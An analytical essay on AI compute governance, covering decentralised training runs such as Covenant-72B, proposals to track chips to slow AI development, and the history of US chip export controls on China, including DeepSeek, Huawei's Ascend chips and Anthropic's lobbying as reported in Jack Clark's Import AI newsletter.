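Clark (2026) described in *ImportAI 449* how about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained Covenant-72B over the internet. Anyone could join, and software running on a blockchain scored each participant's contribution and decided which to include. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, against 65.7 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as much text. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Clark judged Covenant "a long way from the frontier", where developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

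Covenant-72B demonstrates the engineering well, but it is weak evidence that policy no longer works. Its 160 chips would fit in a small part of an ordinary data centre, so anyone watching for giant clusters would have missed the run even if all the chips had been in one room. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a twentieth of the European threshold.

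The growth of decentralised training is more worrying for regulators than the model. In *Import AI 439*, Clark (2026) relayed Epoch AI's estimate that compute was growing twentyfold a year in decentralised runs and fivefold in frontier runs. The decentralised runs were then about 1,000 times smaller. At those rates, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in about five years (4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024). Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years.

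Epoch AI does not expect this to happen, because it doubts that the networks can attract enough machines, though it thinks the engineering could probably work at frontier scale. The largest network it found, Templar, ran at about a 300th of the speed of a frontier data centre. Folding@home, the biggest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have done a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. A network with equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's, some $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Epoch AI concludes that rapid growth could last another three to six years. That range includes the catch-up date, but only if decentralised AI can attract money on the scale of Bitcoin. If Patel is right about chip prices, owners will also have fewer idle chips to lend.

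Clark gave the same answer, "Probably not", on whether decentralised runs would rival the frontier. He called decentralised training "a political technology" that could let universities, governments and independent groups build large models together, when only about five companies can build them now. In 2023 he had mostly described the technique as a threat to governance, but by 2026 he was giving at least as much space to its potential benefits.

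However, a decentralised run could cross a fixed legal threshold while still well behind the frontier. At twentyfold growth a year, such a run would pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP about a year after Covenant-72B and 10<sup>26</sup> less than a year after that. The EU would consider the resulting model a systemic risk, and there might be no single developer to hold responsible.

Kryś and colleagues also describe how a determined developer could avoid detection by splitting a training run among several cloud companies and keeping each part below the reporting threshold. The companies might spot the pattern by comparing their traffic records, but INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged data only about every 38 minutes, and a developer could make the timing irregular. Ball made the same point about proposals to have data centres check the identity of large customers, arguing that a compute limit in such a rule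 gives evaders "precise instructions". He thought training on millions of home computers was unlikely, but said that splitting a run into three or four parts might be enough to evade the rule.

Compute still matters under either reply. Kryś and colleagues say the new methods change how developers can use chips but don't reduce how many they need. The largest companies can adopt the methods too, so Kryś and colleagues expect them to stay ahead and export controls to remain relevant. Distributed training mainly weakens detectability, one of the four properties that Sastry and colleagues named. Someone still has to make and sell every chip, but a government that wanted to keep control would have to follow the chips from the factory, which is more intrusive than watching a few dozen buildings.

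### Using compute to slow AI down

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders think superhuman AI would kill everyone, have listed measures governments could take. According to Clark's summary of their paper in *Import AI 421*, governments would track chip shipments, build location tracking into the hardware, and gather compute into a small number of registered data centres open to inspection. They would monitor chip factories and be able to shut them down. They would also monitor sales of consumer hardware, a measure that the spread of decentralised training would affect. Measures that don't involve chips include limits on releasing powerful open-weight models and monitoring of important AI researchers.

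Clark's comment was much narrower than the list. He wrote that society cannot currently choose to stop the creation of a superintelligence, and added, "That seems bad!" He wanted society to have the option to slow or stop it, and thought it useful to work out what that would take. He did not say that anyone should use the option, or that he supported tracking researchers or restricting open models.

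A year earlier, in issue 381, he had covered a gentler scheme called "Chips for Peace", by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, one of Sastry's co-authors. Member countries would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI widely. They would also use their control of the chip supply to stop countries outside the agreement from undercutting it. Chips would be both an incentive to join and a means of control, but only while the members make nearly all the good ones.

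Clark's support for "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement by AI company employees, is much firmer. In issue 467 he called such statements "an essential prerequisite" for dealing with the problem, and wrote that some levels of intelligence might be "for now, too dangerous to reach for". He also signed the statement, and the blogger Zvi lists him among the Anthropic signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company. Clark mentioned in issue 467 that Anthropic co-founders had signed, but not that he was one of them.

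The statement does not define pacing. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* takes it to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed. Compute is only a rough guide to capability, for the reasons Ball gave, but capability is also hard to measure directly. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that developers report their systems' capabilities, but acknowledges that benchmarks often fail to capture the ones that matter. It therefore also recommends mandatory reports on hardware stockpiles. The MIRI researchers wanted international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon, because every year of delay leaves more chips to find.

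## Chip export controls and China

Since 2022 the United States has tried to limit China's AI development by controlling the sale of chips and the machines that make them. Clark has written about the results, and his company has lobbied for stricter rules.

### The rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), China was using such technology to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The White House also wanted to stay ahead. A month earlier, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as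 AI. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a think tank in Washington.)

A seller needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse, for any chip that could do at least 300 trillion operations a second and also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by Greg Allen, explains that chips need links that fast when they work together in data centres, so Chinese customers could still buy powerful processors for games consoles. The rule also bound foreign chipmakers, because they all depend on American software or equipment.

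The US simultaneously cut off China's access to AI chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them, and the components of those machines. Cutting off the chips alone could have backfired. Nvidia had about 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China, so banning its chips would have given Chinese designers the customers they needed to catch up. The other three restrictions were meant to stop Chinese companies from meeting that demand with good chips of their own. For processors, the equipment restrictions began at the 16 or 14 nanometre level, with smaller numbers labelling more advanced manufacturing processes. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel.

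The ban covered every buyer in China because a narrower one had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres. The centres got the chips through shell companies and went on building some of the world's leading supercomputers.

### From a ban to case-by-case licences

Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, an H100 with slower links, which stayed within the rule. The Commerce Department closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the condition about links. The International Center for Law & Economics's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* dates another expansion to December 2024. Nvidia then had the H20, a weaker chip designed for the new limits. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months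 later.

The Biden administration issued its "diffusion rule" on 13 January 2025, the same day as CSIS's podcast on the subject, *AI Diffusion Framework*. The rule limited how many advanced chips most countries could import, partly to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply.

According to the legal publisher JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips and AMD its MI325X chips to China for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. Officials have judged such sales case by case since January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

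The new limit is a "total processing performance" of 21,000. This score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200 and H100 both do about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so they score about 16,000. The 2022 limit was 4,800 on the same scale.

Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay orders from American customers, and an American laboratory must test samples of the chips. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. A seller may ship to China, in total, no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to users in the United States. American users would therefore have at least twice as many of any such chip, plus all the newer ones that China cannot buy. The rule protects an American lead in compute, but it ends the attempt to keep chips of this class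 out of China.

Deliveries have lagged far behind approvals. Records released by a House committee in November 2026 list licences, approved between December 2025 and May 2026, for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". If every chip matched an H100, together they could do about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in a hundred days at 40 per cent utilisation, about thirty times the threshold in Biden's executive order.

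In July, however, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported. Beijing was part of the reason. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China had approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company apparently had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland.

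Washington has since tightened the rules on renting chips. Chinese companies could use advanced American chips in data centres abroad without importing them. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department began to close this route by requiring licences for chips sent to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. According to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), the rule takes effect after 90 days, in mid-February 2027. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping met three days after the announcement and left their dispute over AI chips unresolved.

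Washington's brief export restrictions on two of Anthropic's own models in June 2026 were a control on models and not on chips.

### DeepSeek and the embargo

Clark was slow to comment on the 2022 rules. He did not mention them in issue 305, which came out four days later, or in *Import AI 306* (Clark, 2022). In late October, he gave them one short paragraph in *Import AI 307* (Clark, 2022), under the label "CHIPLOMACY". He recommended Allen's analysis, summed up the policy as an attempt to destroy China's growing chip industry, and told readers to prepare for a Chinese response. He did not say whether he approved. China later found an effective response. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that Chinese export controls on rare earths, a group of industrially important metals, "spooked" Washington into its softer line.

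Clark took a much stronger position in December 2024, in issue 393 of Import AI. He quoted Liang Wenfeng, founder of DeepSeek, which Clark considered probably China's best AI research team for its size. "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips," Liang had said in an interview. Liang also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the world's best to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to worse model designs and training methods, and the other to learning less from their data.

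Clark concluded that compute was "the only thing" keeping Chinese companies from reaching the Western frontier. He thought Chinese labs already had the data, talent, funding and intuitions about scaling. He cited as evidence Alibaba's Qwen, which he called the best open-weight model for code, and a large Tencent model that broadly outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1.

Liang's estimate does not quite support that conclusion. The fourfold figure measures how much more compute Chinese developers would need because their methods were less efficient, even if they could buy any chip. The embargo is a further disadvantage. A laboratory with a quarter of its rival's chips and a fourfold handicap in efficiency effectively has a sixteenth of its rival's compute. If Liang was right, Chinese laboratories lacked know-how as well as chips, and they could make up some of the difference through research.

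A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. Clark wrote in *Import AI 397* that it broadly matched OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tasks. His headline was "DeepSeek means AI proliferation is guaranteed". He was most struck that, after training R1, DeepSeek collected 800,000 samples, many of them worked solutions, and used them to train ordinary open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta, which then became good at reasoning too.

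This second step takes very little compute. If each sample were 10,000 tokens long, one pass through all of them with a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 3.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, or about a day on 100 H100s. Clark wrote that anyone who wanted to control AI would have to control access to the best models' reasoning as well as compute and electricity. He thought it was already too late for that because DeepSeek had published R1's weights.

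Issue 393 implies that chip controls hold China back, while issue 397 treats control as largely lost. Most of the apparent conflict disappears once we separate the spread of existing capabilities from the development of new ones. Export controls can do little about the spread, because people can copy a published model for almost nothing. They can still affect who trains the next and better model, which takes far more compute than imitating the last one. They also affect how much a country can use the models it has, since every running copy needs chips. A country with few chips can serve fewer users and run fewer AI agents.

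The two issues do conflict over the size of the American lead. In December Clark wrote that a shortage of compute was holding Chinese laboratories back from the frontier. In January he wrote that R1 challenged the idea that Western companies had a significant lead. The embargo had evidently not kept DeepSeek far behind OpenAI on reasoning. But DeepSeek had trained R1's base model on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the rules tightened in 2023, so R1 was a poor test of the later rules. DeepSeek has also fallen behind since then. In the British study that Clark covered in 2026, its V4-Pro was among the open models that trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks.

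### Huawei's chips as a substitute

If China could make enough good accelerators, American licences would matter much less. In issue 409 (April 2025), Clark reported that Huawei had trained Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model, on 8,192 of its own Ascend chips. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it on 13.2 trillion tokens took about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is right at the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and about 20 times the compute used to train the decentralised model Covenant-72B.

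Clark judged Pangu good but not world-leading. It beat DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 on some tests, but tied with or lost to DeepSeek on several widely used ones. He called the model an "important proof-point" that developers could train large models on a Chinese-designed chip, and saw the Chinese and Western industries growing apart in hardware and software.

He also cautioned that the Ascend chips used components from outside China, and that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, was rumoured to have made them. If the rumours were true, Pangu is better evidence of a leak in the controls than of Chinese self-sufficiency, and the United States could try to stop the leak.

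Clark gave no utilisation figure for Pangu Ultra. Huawei reported 30 per cent utilisation on about 6,000 Ascend chips for a later model, Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters but uses only a fraction of them on each token. That is somewhat lower than the 36 per cent INTELLECT-1 reached across three continents, though models like Pangu Ultra MoE are harder to run efficiently.

These runs show that Ascend chips can train a large model. They give little evidence of how many China can make, and Huawei looks weakest on production volume. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, rejected this in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, arguing that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that there are signs the controls are working.

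### Anthropic's case for stricter controls

Anthropic has consistently wanted tighter rules. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the company told the Commerce Department that the diffusion rule was "essential to winning strategic competition with China" and to curbing smuggling, and asked the government to keep and strengthen it. The government withdrew the rule about two weeks later.

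Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had explained the reasoning in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that developers use any gain in efficiency to build better models, so DeepSeek's cheaper methods would not reduce the demand for chips. He expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips, and that export controls would determine whether China could build it at the same time as the United States. His forecast about spending has held up well so far, as is clear from Anthropic's own bills. The rest of the argument depends on how much a country gains by building such AI first.

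Clark argued for strong chip controls when he testified before the House Select Committee on China in June 2025. That December, Anthropic's head of national security testified to a Senate subcommittee (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Trump announced the H200 sales six days later.

### The case against the controls

*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called chip export controls on China largely a failure "since day one". ITIF accepted that the United States should keep advanced AI technology from the Chinese military. But it thought that cutting American companies off from the whole Chinese market was "a cure worse than the disease", and would hurt the economy and national security.

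The history of Intel's processors is a good reason to doubt that Washington can separate military from civilian buyers, and the new licences raise the same problem again. All four Chinese companies highlighted in the House committee's report are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military backing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

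Critics also argue that scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient. Liang gave them some support in the interview Clark quoted, saying that DeepSeek's goal required research into getting "greater capability with limited resources". DeepSeek probably did develop better methods because it had fewer chips, but Liang, who knew the trade-off well, clearly still wanted more chips. DeepSeek also published many of its methods, so American laboratories could use them too, and with more chips.

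A more practical objection is that the controls can be evaded. Chinese companies have rented chips abroad, smugglers have supplied others, and distributed training could help owners of small clusters pool their computing power. Anthropic conceded that evasion happens when it asked for action against smuggling. A few thousand smuggled chips would be enough for a training run like Pangu Ultra's, but competing at the frontier takes hundreds of thousands, which are much harder to hide. The government could soon license the sale of more chips to China than most smugglers could supply.

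The best-supported objection to the controls is that they build up Chinese chipmakers. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports Nvidia's argument that the United States is better off if China depends on American-designed chips. Customers who write their software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, but a ban forces them to. James reported that by August 2026 Chinese chips had taken over the domestic market and Nvidia's H200 had arrived too late.

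CSIS had anticipated this in 2022 and relied on the equipment controls to prevent it. By that account, Huawei can win nearly every customer in China and still fall far short of meeting their needs. Beijing's reluctance to allow H200 imports also weakens Nvidia's argument, since Washington cannot keep China dependent on chips that China declines to buy. Nvidia could plausibly reply that the controls caused this reluctance. But China was already pursuing self-sufficiency before 2022 and had been stockpiling chipmaking equipment in case of a ban.

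ICLE argues that the dispute is mainly about how soon AI will advance. Someone who expects decisive advances within a few years should care most about how many chips China has now, and accept that the controls will strengthen Huawei in the 2030s. Someone who expects slower progress should worry more about creating a lasting competitor. Anthropic's leaders expect fast progress, so they would have reason to support the controls even without a commercial interest in them.

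### Clark's reporting and his employer's interests

They have a commercial interest in the controls, which hold back DeepSeek, Moonshot and other competitors and leave more chips for buyers outside China. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell chips to China. Clark states on his *About* page that he co-founded Anthropic. In issue 393, he compared DeepSeek with Anthropic without reminding readers of this connection, although his conclusion was the one most useful to the company's lobbying.

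The newsletter has reported evidence that complicates the case for export controls, which a newsletter written to promote them would probably have played down. In the same month that Anthropic told the government that the diffusion rule was essential, Clark reported that Huawei could train a competitive model without Nvidia. He also wrote that R1 had defeated several forms of control, and that Chinese companies might get around the embargo by pooling their chips.

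But none of these items contradicts Anthropic's position on what the government should do. Someone who favours strict controls can see Huawei's progress or pooled chips as a reason to tighten them. Clark reported what Chinese laboratories had achieved under the embargo but did not weigh it against the harms that ITIF and Nvidia complain of, such as lost American sales and stronger Chinese suppliers.
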